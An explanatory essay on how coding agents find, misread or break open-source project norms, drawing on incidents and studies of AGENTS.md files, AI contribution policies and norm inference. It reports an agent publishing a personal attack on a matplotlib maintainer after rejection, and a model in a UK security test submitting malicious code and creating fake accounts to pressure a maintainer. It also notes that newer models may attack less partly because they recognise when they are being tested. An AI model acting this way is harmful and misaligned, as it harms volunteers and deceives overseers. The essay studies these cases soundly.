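At the 2026 EuroPython conference, pyOpenSci, an organization that supports scientific Python software, held a focus group with fifteen maintainers from scientific Python and Linux projects. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that the organizers expected to hear about the time it takes to review AI-assisted code, but the discussion kept returning to the loss of human connection. Many maintainers had found it rewarding to help someone fix a bug and watch that person's skills grow.

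They could no longer be sure that such a person existed. One maintainer told a contributor that their work looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that they had written it themselves the night before. Participants also described "karma farming", in which people open many pull requests on well-known projects to improve their GitHub profiles. One maintainer had redone minor fixes from bots by hand to avoid crediting an agent. The fifteen people in this pilot session were not a representative sample, though they ranged from those who refuse to use AI tools to those who have fully embraced them.

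Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience maintaining SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of its incoming pull requests involve AI, and writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that early AI fixes treated symptoms without touching the underlying bug, while those of the past year are roughly right. De Icaza runs AI reviewers on each patch before reading it closely, and sometimes finishes abandoned ones. People who once sent only bug reports now send detailed pull requests, and de Icaza is grateful for them.

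De Icaza welcomes a pull request because it shows that a real user hit a real problem, and actual users are also first on Lamb's list. They disagree more narrowly, about whether the pull request itself proves there is such a user. Assuming so may be safe at SwiftTerm, but it is hard to justify at DataFusion, where some of the accounts had each submitted more than 500 pull requests.

Both also object to contributors who paste review comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. They expect the person who submits a change to understand it and take part in the review. Before AI tools, projects had little reason to write this down, because people could seldom produce a change they did not understand.

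De Icaza would judge contributions by that kind of accountability instead of by how the code was written. Godot, a game engine, has stricter rules. De Icaza offered it a small fix that was already in production use and disclosed the AI workflow behind it, and the project rejected the fix under those rules. The fix was meant to test whether Godot would accept some 60 to 80 improvements that de Icaza's team had built in its own copy of the engine. The team now keeps such patches to itself, so they will never appear in any study of the pull requests that Godot turned down.

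## Cases where bots and agents broke a project's norms

Software projects were dealing with bot contributors several years before language models could write a pull request. Those early bots mostly caused confusion or irritation. In 2026, one agent published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its patch, and another sent malicious code to a real project during a security test. In a dispute at Node.js the same year, the agent was under the control of a trusted developer, who used it to write more code than some colleagues thought the project should accept.

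### Bots before coding agents

In 2018, open source Java projects received small bug fixes from "Luc Esape", a fake human identity that researchers had given to a bot called Repairnator. Maintainers merged five of the fixes. Repairnator watched public projects for failed builds and searched for a change that would make the tests pass. Monperrus and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*. They wanted to see whether developers would accept the bot's patches as they would a person's, and later disclosed on the pull requests that a bot had written the patches.

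Maintainers at the time assumed that a contributor with a human name was human, and few contribution guides had reason to mention it. The bot could not have found this norm, because it worked only from code and test results. Its creators understood the norm and relied on it to disguise the bot as a person. They also ran into a written rule based on the same assumption when a maintainer of the Eclipse Ditto project asked the contributor to sign the Eclipse Foundation's license agreement. The researchers doubted that a bot could sign one.

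Bots that projects had chosen to install caused milder trouble. For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 maintainers, contributors and bot developers about bots in pull requests. The main complaint was noise. The bots wrote long comments, posted too often or at bad moments, and did things nobody had asked for. A person would soon notice colleagues' annoyance and cut back, but the bots of that period followed fixed scripts, so they carried on until someone changed their settings.

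### The matplotlib issue kept for newcomers

In February 2026, matplotlib, the Python plotting library, had an open issue labeled "Good first issue" that proposed replacing a function from the numerical library NumPy with faster equivalents. On February 10, an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for it. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended through its own accounts.

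The agent's first attempt was careless. By its own account in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The automated checks failed almost immediately, because the replacement doesn't work when the arrays have different numbers of dimensions. The agent then limited the change to a few places it had found to be safe. It also planned to look for more good first issues "to build experience with open-source workflows".

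Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request without a technical review. According to Fuqua's *The Agentic Smack-Down*, Shambaugh noted that the account's website identified it as an AI agent, and he pointed to the discussion under the issue. He explained in the closing comment that the issue was meant for human contributors.

The agent described what it did next in its own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's GitHub history and found at least seven merged performance improvements. It then published a blog post with Shambaugh's name in the title and linked to it from the closed pull request. The post was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Its main argument, which the agent repeated in the log, was that matplotlib had merged a 25% speedup from Shambaugh but refused the agent's 36% speedup (13.18 microseconds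 instead of 20.63), so the refusal had to be about ego.

That argument is a bad inference from the project's history to its norms. Shambaugh's merged pull requests are evidence of which performance improvements matplotlib wants, but not of who should take an issue set aside for beginners, and that was the only reason for closing the pull request.

Tim Hoffmann, a core developer, explained the reason in the thread. As Fuqua reports it, the issue was there to teach a newcomer how to work with the project, and an agent doesn't need that lesson. This reason applies only to issues with this label, and it would still hold if reviewing took no effort. Hoffmann also made an argument that applies to every agent pull request. He said that "agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code", because a few core developers still do all the reviewing by hand.

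Shambaugh replied to the agent at some length and fairly gently, telling it that a contributor who disagrees with a closure should first ask for an explanation. The personal attack would normally have led to an immediate ban, but Shambaugh held off to see how the situation developed. The agent later published an apology but did not take the attack down.

### Whether matplotlib had written the norm down

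Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, wrote on February 12 that matplotlib had a clear published policy on generative AI and that the pull request ignored it. Shambaugh likewise told the agent that the contribution guide or the comments on the issue would have led it to the right conclusion. Dated copies of the guide only partly support this.

In July 2025, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* said that "any contributions are welcome" and described good first issues as particularly suited to new contributors, but it did not reserve them for anyone. Its section on AI asked people to be wary of posting a model's output as comments and to make sure they understood any code a model had helped with. By November, the version for developers was stricter. It asked contributors to add value from their own competence and warned that maintainers might reject low-value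 contributions that seemed AI-generated. It still had no rule about agents, and the passage on good first issues had not changed.

Matplotlib had a ban on agents by February 23. On that day, Golin (2026) quoted matplotlib's policy and asked the developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, to vote on copying it. Under the quoted policy, posting AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents was "strictly forbidden". It is unclear whether matplotlib added this rule before or after the agent's pull request of February 10.

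If the sentence came earlier, the agent broke a written rule that it could have found by opening one file. If it came later, the guide would have required the agent's operator to understand the patch, but would also have told an agent reading about good first issues that any contribution was welcome. In either case, the best evidence was the discussion under the issue. The agent logged that it analyzed the issue, but not whether it read the comments.

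By June 2026, Matplotlib had put the norm in writing. Its guide now says that good first issues are for newcomers with a genuine interest in the project, in the hope that they will stay, and that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for these issues. It also lists letting agents open issues or pull requests, or post comments, as an unacceptable use of AI. The pull request template has a new section where contributors disclose how they used AI.

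The new guide also settled a question that had come up at NuttX. One participant there thought the ban on automated posting was too strict, because a contributor who writes the code but struggles with English might want an AI tool to describe the change. Golin thought it was fair to use AI for the description, but not to have an agent submit the change with no person involved. Matplotlib's maintainers similarly let contributors use AI to translate or proofread their own comments, provided the wording stays close to the original.

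### What is known about the agent's autonomy

The public record consists of the agent's posts, its comments and the times of its actions on GitHub. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), Shambaugh used those times to reconstruct 59 hours of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours into this period, which also included the apology. One person could not have done all of it by hand, but somebody could have sent the agent an instruction at any point. Shambaugh made the same distinction in a later interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

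Most other information comes from the agent's operator, who left the agent running for six days after the attack and then contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026). The operator called the project a social experiment and had given the agent the broad task of finding bugs in scientific open source software, fixing them and opening pull requests. The agent set its own reminders to check for mentions, find repositories and respond to issues. It ran on a virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single provider saw everything it did. The AI Incident Database lists the language model involved as unknown.

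The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and recalled reacting to the complaints that followed only by telling the agent to act more professionally. One line of the statement reads as though the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the surrounding lines suggest that a "not" is missing.

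The operator also shared SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It had one line about reading the documentation and checking the context before asking for help, but nothing about a project's rules or the possibility that maintainers might not want an agent's work.

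The file contains an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. A few have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others look like a model's writing. So the operator's instructions may have made a confrontation likely from the start, or the agent may have made itself more combative over time.

We can only infer whether the agent attacked Shambaugh without being told to. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The speed of the research and writing, the apology, and the absence of further attacks all favor the first possibility. But nobody can verify the operator's identity or the file, and the only public record of the agent's actions is its activity on GitHub. The agent's comments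 are of little help. In one, it mentioned guidance that came after the incident, but it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

The person the agent attacked estimated these odds and also collected most of the evidence. The odds help explain the attack more than they help explain the broken norm. Even if the operator ordered the post, nothing suggests that anyone picked the issue for the agent, and the operator's instructions gave it no reason to ask whether the issue was meant for it.

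Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent and asked GitHub not to delete the account so the record would stay public. The account was no longer active by the time Shambaugh published the operator's statement.

### A 19,000-line pull request at Node.js

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and much of the internet's server software depends on it. Matteo Collina sits on its Technical Steering Committee, which has the final say on technical questions. Over Christmas 2025, Collina began building a virtual file system, which would let programs treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. Developers had wanted one for years. In Platformatic's *Why Node.js needs a virtual file system*, Collina wrote that a pull request of this size would normally take months of full-time work, and that Claude Code made it possible by handling the tedious parts, such as the many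 variants of each file operation.

Collina's account gives the pull request's size as almost 14,000 lines in 66 files. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) gives about 19,000 lines in 100 files, presumably because the pull request kept growing.

Fedor Indutny, a former member of the committee, objected in a discussion of *Node.js needs a virtual file system* that code mostly generated by Claude Code and then reviewed by its submitter went against the spirit of the project. Indutny also thought it violated the contribution guide's Developer's Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their work. The certificate is a written rule about where code comes from and does not address how much of it arrives at once.

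On March 18, Indutny launched a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, asking the committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development and to refuse model-generated rewrites of the project's core. More than 80 developers signed it publicly, according to Node.js Tech Stack.

Other developers, commenting on Reddit, were largely in favor of AI but against pull requests of more than 10,000 lines, according to a summary in Node Weekly (2026). They were not necessarily maintainers, so their agreement is weak evidence of a norm inside the project. But it suggests that a ban on AI would not have addressed what bothered many people, since a change that long is hard to review whoever wrote it.

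Collina's standing complicates the case because reputation affects how people review a change. Indutny acknowledged this, reasoning that someone with long experience and a deep understanding of the code is less likely to submit careless work. Reviewers who assume this can accept a bigger change from an insider than from a stranger. But the assumption dates from when insiders had to write the code themselves, and much of their understanding came from writing it. Indutny worried that generated code looks plausible enough that a quick review would miss its mistakes in unusual cases.

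An agent would have had trouble finding a size limit. It could have compared the pull request with earlier ones and warned Collina that it was unusually large. But it could not have learned from past merges how much extra length reviewers allow a committee member, or whether they would allow it for generated code. The people involved also disagreed about this. In May, InfoQ still described the file system as a proposal under discussion.

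### A security test that reached a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

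Few projects would write down that contributors must not sabotage the software or invent people to support their case. An agent doesn't need a project's documents to learn this, because practically every project has the same expectation. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the attack had happened. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against the explanation that the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so it could evidently state the norm and still break it.

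A model may not believe what a tester tells it, so the first explanation remains possible. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognizing the test.

### Norms not found, misread or not followed

An agent that breaks a norm may never have seen the evidence for it, may have drawn the wrong conclusion from that evidence, or may have understood the norm and acted against it. Better searching helps only an agent that would have complied had it known the norm, and better inference helps only one that misunderstood the evidence. If an agent can state the norm and still breaks it, its developers have to change how it behaves, or its operator has to block the action.

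| Conduct | Closest category | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Repairnator's human identity | Known but not followed, by the researchers | The disguise served a purpose only if maintainers might treat a bot differently |
| Noisy pull request bots | Not found | Fixed scripts could not take in people's reactions |
| Patch for matplotlib's newcomer issue | Misread, possibly also not found | The agent treated the label as an invitation and planned to seek out more such issues |
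| Attack on Shambaugh | Known but not followed | The agent had received the reason for the closure, and its own instructions ruled out abusive behavior |
| Node.js file system | Misread, if there was a norm | An experienced insider expected reviewers to accept a change of this size |
| Malicious code in the institute's test | Known but not followed | The model often called such an attack harmful when asked |

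The attack on Shambaugh is the least certain of these cases. The agent also had instructions to push back and call things out, so it may have considered the post legitimate criticism, which would make this a misreading. If the operator ordered the post, the operator was also at fault. A full session log would show which files and comments the agent opened before it submitted the patch, and what messages it received before it published the attack.

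## What contribution guides and agent instruction files tell an agent

An agent can read some of a project's norms directly, because many maintainers now write them down for agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 GitHub repositories for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. These were all the repositories GitHub's search returned on October 16, 2026, that had at least 1,000 stars, had recent activity and were written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had at least one of the two files, as did 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars. Counting other formats, such as Copilot's, raises the overall share only to 29.1%. In most popular projects, an agent still has to rely on the contribution guide, the code and the project's history.

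### What projects write for agents

Zarzycki treated each repository's files as one instruction set and used Anthropic's models to split the sets into 341,852 statements and label each one. The median set has 818 words, and 98.2% of sets contain at least one rule. On average, rules make up about half of a set's statements, and the rest describe the project or list things like commands. Rules most often concern code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. About half of the sets have a rule about verifying work before calling it finished.

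Newcomers used to learn some of these rules in review. Among files with rules on pull request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence that the change works, 24.2% require the project's template, and 23.3% require links to related issues. The template rule is especially useful to agents, which may otherwise never see the template.

Other text in these files probably adds little. About 16% of the sets carry the signature of a command that has an agent look through the repository and write the file. A file written that way can hardly contain a norm that exists only in maintainers' heads. But across all sets, with or without that signature, people or agents later edited four in five, and maintainers may have added such norms then.

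### Rules without reasons

According to the census, 74.0% of directives (statements that require, forbid, recommend or permit something) give no reason. Only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of their directives.

Knowing the reason for a rule helps an agent handle cases the rule's author didn't have in mind. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) includes the compiler opshin, whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Suppose the file instead said only "run the tests for the files you changed". An agent that had just altered a function used all over the compiler would not know whether to run the full suite. One full run before submitting is probably worth it if the rule exists to save time, but pointless if the rule exists because the other tests need a password that outsiders lack.

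An agent that knows the reason for a rule can also apply it to cases the rule doesn't mention. Matplotlib, for example, keeps good first issues for newcomers who might stay. An agent could use this reason, which the label alone doesn't give, to work out that it should also leave alone an unlabeled issue that a maintainer is explaining to a beginner.

When a rule comes with a reason, an agent may decide that the reason doesn't apply and break the rule, even if maintainers meant it to be absolute. Zarzycki considers it an open question whether reasons change what agents do.

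Models produced the labels behind these figures, and a person checked only a small sample. Zarzycki coded 60 statements before seeing the models' labels. Excluding references such as lists of commands, the models agreed with Zarzycki on whether a statement was a description or a rule 82–83% of the time. They agreed on its broad subject area only 43–50% of the time, and on its specific subject 32–37% of the time. The models agreed with each other much more closely, so asking another model would not have revealed this disagreement. Because only one person coded the statements, it is also unknown how often two people would agree.

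The 98.2% figure is fairly reliable, because a set needs only one rule to count and most sets have many statements. The ranking of topics is much less certain. The check did not cover reasons, so the 74.0% depends entirely on the models' judgment. The disagreement about topics could also matter in practice, because an agent that looks up only the rules filed under "testing" may miss one that a maintainer would have put there.

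### Projects that contradict each other

Some coding agents add a line to each commit message naming themselves as a co-author. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit this attribution, and about half as many (59 repositories) require it. Rules on pull requests more often require disclosure of AI use (5.8%) than prohibit it (1.9%). These commit and pull request rules mostly come from different projects, so the difference is mostly not due to projects wanting the disclosure in the pull request instead of the commit.

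Any default an agent follows will therefore break some project's rule, and the agent can't infer what the next project wants from what most projects want. Most repositories with commit-message rules have none about attribution, so the agent will usually have to act without one. If it finds a ban on attribution that gives no reason, it can't tell whether the maintainers want a tidy history or object to any mention of AI, including in the pull request.

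The contradictions also affect research. Studies that identify agents' work by these co-author lines will undercount it in projects that forbid them.

Projects also disagree on how reviewers should treat style. Among files with rules on code review, 7.0% include a rule to check style and 7.7% include a rule not to quibble over it.

### Rules on AI contributions

Many projects put their AI contribution rules in the contribution guide. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories and found such rules in 118. They looked mainly at contribution guides and files with names like AI_POLICY.md, so they would have missed rules that appear only in a template or an instruction file.

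Of the 118 policies, 51% welcome AI-assisted contributions, 27% permit them and 22% discourage them. Most (74%) require a person to review the work and take responsibility for it. Hora and Robbes also report that 51% require disclosure of AI use, but that count includes the policy of Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, which only encourages it. Four policies say that contributors need not disclose AI use, including that of the database ClickHouse, which compares AI to a keyboard.

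A policy that welcomes AI may still exclude agents working alone. The uv project, which develops a tool for installing Python packages, is among the 51%. It supports using AI to write code but does not allow autonomous agents, and an agent that read only the first sentence of the policy would miss that ban.

Hora and Robbes criticize policies that require disclosure only for "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use of AI. These words are harder to apply to a person who accepted a few suggested lines than to a coding agent that drafted the whole patch, which is substantial use by any reading.

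Yang and colleagues looked at why projects chose their rules. They sorted their 67 projects by the main idea behind the policies, as of February 2026:

- Forty accept AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof that a person has checked it.
- Fourteen reject it in principle.
- Thirteen apply their usual quality standards regardless of the tools used.

Because every project in the sample had explicit rules, these numbers do not measure how common each approach is in open source. The categories also overlap. Twenty-three projects mixed approaches, and 43% of the projects that accept AI work under conditions still ban some kinds of it, such as entirely AI-generated pull requests.

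A project's reason for turning away AI-generated code can affect whether it would make an exception. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines such code because the copyright and license status of a model's output is unsettled, and testing by the contributor can't change that. The photo library Immich asks people not to open AI-generated pull requests because they need too much back-and-forth in review. Its maintainers might accept a small fix that a person has checked thoroughly, but a contributor should ask them first.

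Other rules set specific tasks or limits. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste local test output into every pull request that changes how the code works. PyTorch requires an issue that is ready to be worked on. The AGENTS.md file of JabRef, a reference manager, forbids agents to write entire pull requests or automate their submission. Yang and colleagues point out that rules addressed to agents work only if agents read and obey them.

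### Whether instruction files help agents

Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about whether instruction files are worth having because they measured different things. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that the files did not significantly change how many tasks agents solved and made the work more expensive. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents finished faster with a file.

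| | Gloaguen and colleagues | Lulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 138 from 12 repositories with developers' own files, and 300 from 11 popular repositories without any | 124 merged pull requests of at most 100 changed lines, from 10 repositories |
| Agents | Claude Code, Codex with two models, Qwen Code | Codex with one model |
| Comparison | No file, a model-generated file, or the developers' file where there was one | With and without the developers' file |
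| Tasks solved | Up 2.4% with developers' files, down 0.5% and 2% with generated ones, none of it statistically significant | Not measured |
| Effort | Cost up by roughly a fifth, with more steps per task | Median time down 28.6%, median output down 16.6% |

Only the last row contains a conflict, and it is smaller than it looks. Lulla and colleagues used only small tasks and counted the text the model wrote. Most of the text a model processes is input, and the median total of input and output barely changed. They suggest that a description of the project's structure saves the agent from exploring, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested something close to this and found that agents with an instruction file did not reach the relevant code any sooner.

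Agents did follow the files. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Some of that gap may exist because the projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. But agents also ran more tests and used more project-specific tools with a file than without one, which accounts for much of the extra cost.

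Both benchmarks that Gloaguen and colleagues used count a task as solved when the tests pass, so an agent can follow a file this closely without solving more tasks. Installing packages with the maintainers' preferred tool rarely affects whether a bug fix is right, and running more tests helps only if the agent can work out how to fix the failures.

Khatri's later study, from July 2026, supports this explanation. It ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 tasks from three repositories and found no measurable effect on correctness. With so small a sample, the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The failures are more informative. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after the login failed. Khatri concludes that the near misses came from a lack of programming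 skill, which an instruction file cannot supply.

The same study has a small example of a file changing how an agent works. Claude Code ran opshin's whole test suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, which warns that the suite is slow, and 2.44 times with the file in its instructions. The result comes from only a few tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because each used tasks whose difficulty suited a different agent. That explanation seems unnecessary. Lulla and colleagues did not measure correctness, so the studies do not disagree about it, and Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude Code.

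None of these studies measured whether the finished contribution met the project's norms, so the Jinja patch without a changelog entry would have counted as a complete success. The studies don't show whether maintainers who write these files to get changelog entries and small pull requests will get them, though the results for uv are encouraging.

### What happens as rules accumulate

Models that reliably follow a single instruction start to miss some when given many. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes IFScale, a 2025 test in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words. With 500 required words, the best model included only 68% of them. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others got worse steadily. When many words were required, most errors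 were omissions.

Few projects have 500 rules. The files in the census average about 52 statements, roughly half of them rules, so a test with twenty instructions is closer to the average file. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), models followed about 96% of instructions given one at a time. With twenty at once, the share fell to 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

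Maintainers may notice an even steeper decline, because they can send back a pull request over a single missing item. If an agent follows each of n rules with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% per rule, an agent would follow all of twenty rules only 36% of the time.

Instructions can interfere with one another, so the mistakes are not independent. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension and conflict between instructions were an important cause of the decline. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports an example from programming. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 went from 97% to 2%. Both models are now old. They could still write working code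 while breaking more of the style rules, and functional tests don't catch those violations.

These tests differ from work in a repository, where most rules do not apply at any given moment. A rule about commit messages matters only when the agent commits. The agent therefore has fewer rules to follow at once, but it has to remember each one through many steps of other work and recognize when it applies. The instruction to use uv may be easy to follow because it applies as soon as the agent installs something.

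Rearranging an instruction file is unlikely to help much. McMillan (2026) varied the structure of these files in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, and according to Zarzycki's summary, layout made little difference to how well agents followed the instructions. Shortening the file looks more promising. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent needs and can't find in the project's README, such as unusual conventions. Maintainers can also turn mechanical rules, such as line length, into automated checks, which catch mistakes even if the agent forgets the rule.

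### Writing norms as fixed fields

Storing written norms as data can also make them easier to follow. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, audited 50 repositories and found many separate rules about AI, but no project that had combined them into one system for preparing and reviewing contributions. They propose a file called the Agent Governance Manifest, with a structured version for programs and a text version for people.

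The manifest assigns each part of a project a risk level. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests are medium, core code is high, and login code and dependencies are critical. The level determines what evidence a contributor must supply, such as a test report or a statement that a person has checked the change. The contributor's agent drafts this evidence and the contributor confirms it. A maintainer's agent can list what is missing, but only a maintainer can decide whether to merge.

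Gao and colleagues tested the idea with 15 people, each of whom reviewed five sample changes with an agent's help. They identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. The materials included a summary of the risk, so the test shows that reviewers can find a label they were given, but not that the label was right or that they made better decisions about the change. In a second test, another 15 people prepared 45 sets of evidence with their agents. All 45 represented the main facts correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check. Nobody has shown that the manifest works in a real project, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a contributor from ignoring rules or making false statements.

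Fixed fields would be a clear improvement for some norms, such as whether a project allows autonomous agents and whether it wants AI use disclosed in the commit, the pull request or neither. These questions have only a few possible answers, and a field for each would spare agents from searching several files and guessing what an omission means. The picoclaw project already does something similar by asking contributors to choose one of three levels of AI involvement.

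Other norms lose something when maintainers have to reduce them to a field. If a limit of, say, 50 lines replaced "substantial" AI use, the rule would be easy to check, but it would treat a long mechanical renaming as more serious than a short, subtle algorithm. Sorting risk by folder has the same weakness. The prototype would rate a wrong command in the installation guide as low risk and a corrected comment in the login code as critical, but a person reading both changes would immediately see that the wrong command could do more harm.

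The text version of the manifest could preserve some of that judgment if maintainers use it to explain why each field has its value. An agent could then notice when a change fits the field but not the reason for it, and raise this with a maintainer. Some norms, such as whether a feature belongs in the project, have no sensible list of values. For those, the most useful field entry is probably an instruction to ask.

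## Inferring norms from existing code and its history

Most popular projects have no instruction file, but an agent can always read the code. Maintainers accepted nearly all of it, so it is a large sample of work that met their standards. It also contains thousands of regularities, and the agent has to decide which ones people expect new changes to follow and where each one applies.

### Learning conventions by prediction

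Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, called this the "coding convention inference problem" and built a system, NATURALIZE, that handled two parts of it, naming and formatting. NATURALIZE learns conventions from the code programmers write, whereas ordinary formatting tools can enforce only rules that someone has written for them.

NATURALIZE trains an n-gram model on the project's own files. To check a variable name, it finds other names that occur in similar surroundings, tries each one in the code and compares the cross-entropy, which is lower for code that resembles the rest of the project. It suggests a new name only if the change lowers the cross-entropy by at least a set margin. Where the project's code shows no consensus, it usually suggests nothing. It can also learn that some places call for an unusual name, which stops it from replacing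 every rare name with a common one.

In a test on ten popular Java projects, NATURALIZE had to suggest names at half of the possible places, and its suggestions recovered the original name 94% of the time. The test treats the existing name as correct, so it can't show whether the developers would insist on that name.

The researchers therefore also sent 18 patches to five projects, which accepted 14. The developers of JUnit, a testing tool, objected to a patch that renamed a variable from e to t, because "we should consistently use e". When the researchers showed them the existing code behind the suggestion, the developers changed that code too. NATURALIZE had described JUnit's code accurately but inferred the opposite of the norm the developers wanted. The researchers discovered this only by asking them. A better model trained on the same files would probably have made the same mistake with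 more confidence.

### What agents copy without help

Current coding agents pick up conventions from code without a special system. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent or Intent?* with a small web application for managing tasks and projects. They asked four agents, two running Claude models and two running GPT models, to add a feature that could be written in two ways that worked equally well. For example, it could return a task's ID as a number or as text. With no similar code to copy, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the other option and the task description asked them to follow existing conventions, they switched in 359 of 360 runs.

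The agents' behavior was harder to justify when the existing code was inconsistent. The new feature belonged to the application's task-handling code. When the three existing task files used the less obvious option and the three project files did not, the agents adopted that option 96% of the time. When only the project files used it, the agents adopted it 4% of the time. This may be reasonable, since a convention can apply to just one component.

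But the agents also gave some task files more weight than others. GPT-6 Sol returned IDs as text in all 15 runs when the files for updating and listing tasks did so, but in none of 15 runs when the files for creating and updating tasks did. In a similar test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one example in the listing file had more influence than two examples in the other files. Zhu and colleagues could not explain why the listing file mattered so much, and one of the four combinations of agent and convention they tested showed no such effect. A maintainer probably wouldn't consider one of these files more authoritative than the others. The agents seem to have copied a convenient example instead of working out the convention for the project as a whole.

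### How RepoNorm tests a suspected norm

RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, looks for evidence against a pattern before giving it to an agent as a norm. It does this before any coding task begins, so agents can use the same set of norms for many tasks.

A program first finds the explicit sources, which are the project's documents, configuration files and automated workflows, and a model can propose further files. A model then extracts candidate norms, and the program checks that the evidence cited for each one is in the source. A command that appears once in a workflow does not count as an obligation for the whole project.

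Norms that exist only in code take more work to infer. He et al. illustrate the process with Jinja's filters, functions that transform a value inside a template. For example, "first" returns the first item in a list and "sum" adds the items.

RepoNorm indexes the code and uses a model to describe what each function does. In Jinja, RepoNorm finds that "first" and "random" both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. This value represents a missing result, and users can configure how it behaves. The two functions detect the empty list in different ways, so a simple search for similar code might have missed the connection.

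**Hypothesis.** Another model call proposes a norm that would explain the observations. In this case, the norm is that every filter that turns a list into a single value returns "undefined" for an empty list.

**Enumeration.** RepoNorm then lists all the code that the hypothesis might cover, which here means every function in the file containing the filters. A model labels each function it inspects as support, a counterexample, irrelevant or unclear. If there are too many to inspect, RepoNorm samples them and records how many it left out. Searching for "undefined" would have been quicker but would have found mostly functions that fit the hypothesis.

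"First", "last", "random", "min" and "max" support the hypothesis, but "sum" and "join" do not. When there are no items, "sum" returns its starting value, normally zero, and "join", which combines items into a string, returns an empty string.

**Narrowing.** RepoNorm may revise the hypothesis once. It limits the norm to filters that select an item from the list, which excludes "sum" and "join", and then checks the code again. The new boundary makes sense because zero is a reasonable sum for an empty list, but an empty list has no largest item. Without a limit on revisions, a system could keep almost any hypothesis by excluding counterexamples one by one until the supposed norm was just a list of the functions that fit.

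Five filters support the narrowed norm, but "min" and "max" count as one piece of evidence because they share a helper function that checks for empty lists. They would behave alike even if nobody had considered whether they should. "First" and "random" each have their own check, so they are better evidence that Jinja's developers follow a common practice. RepoNorm makes a similar allowance for copied code.

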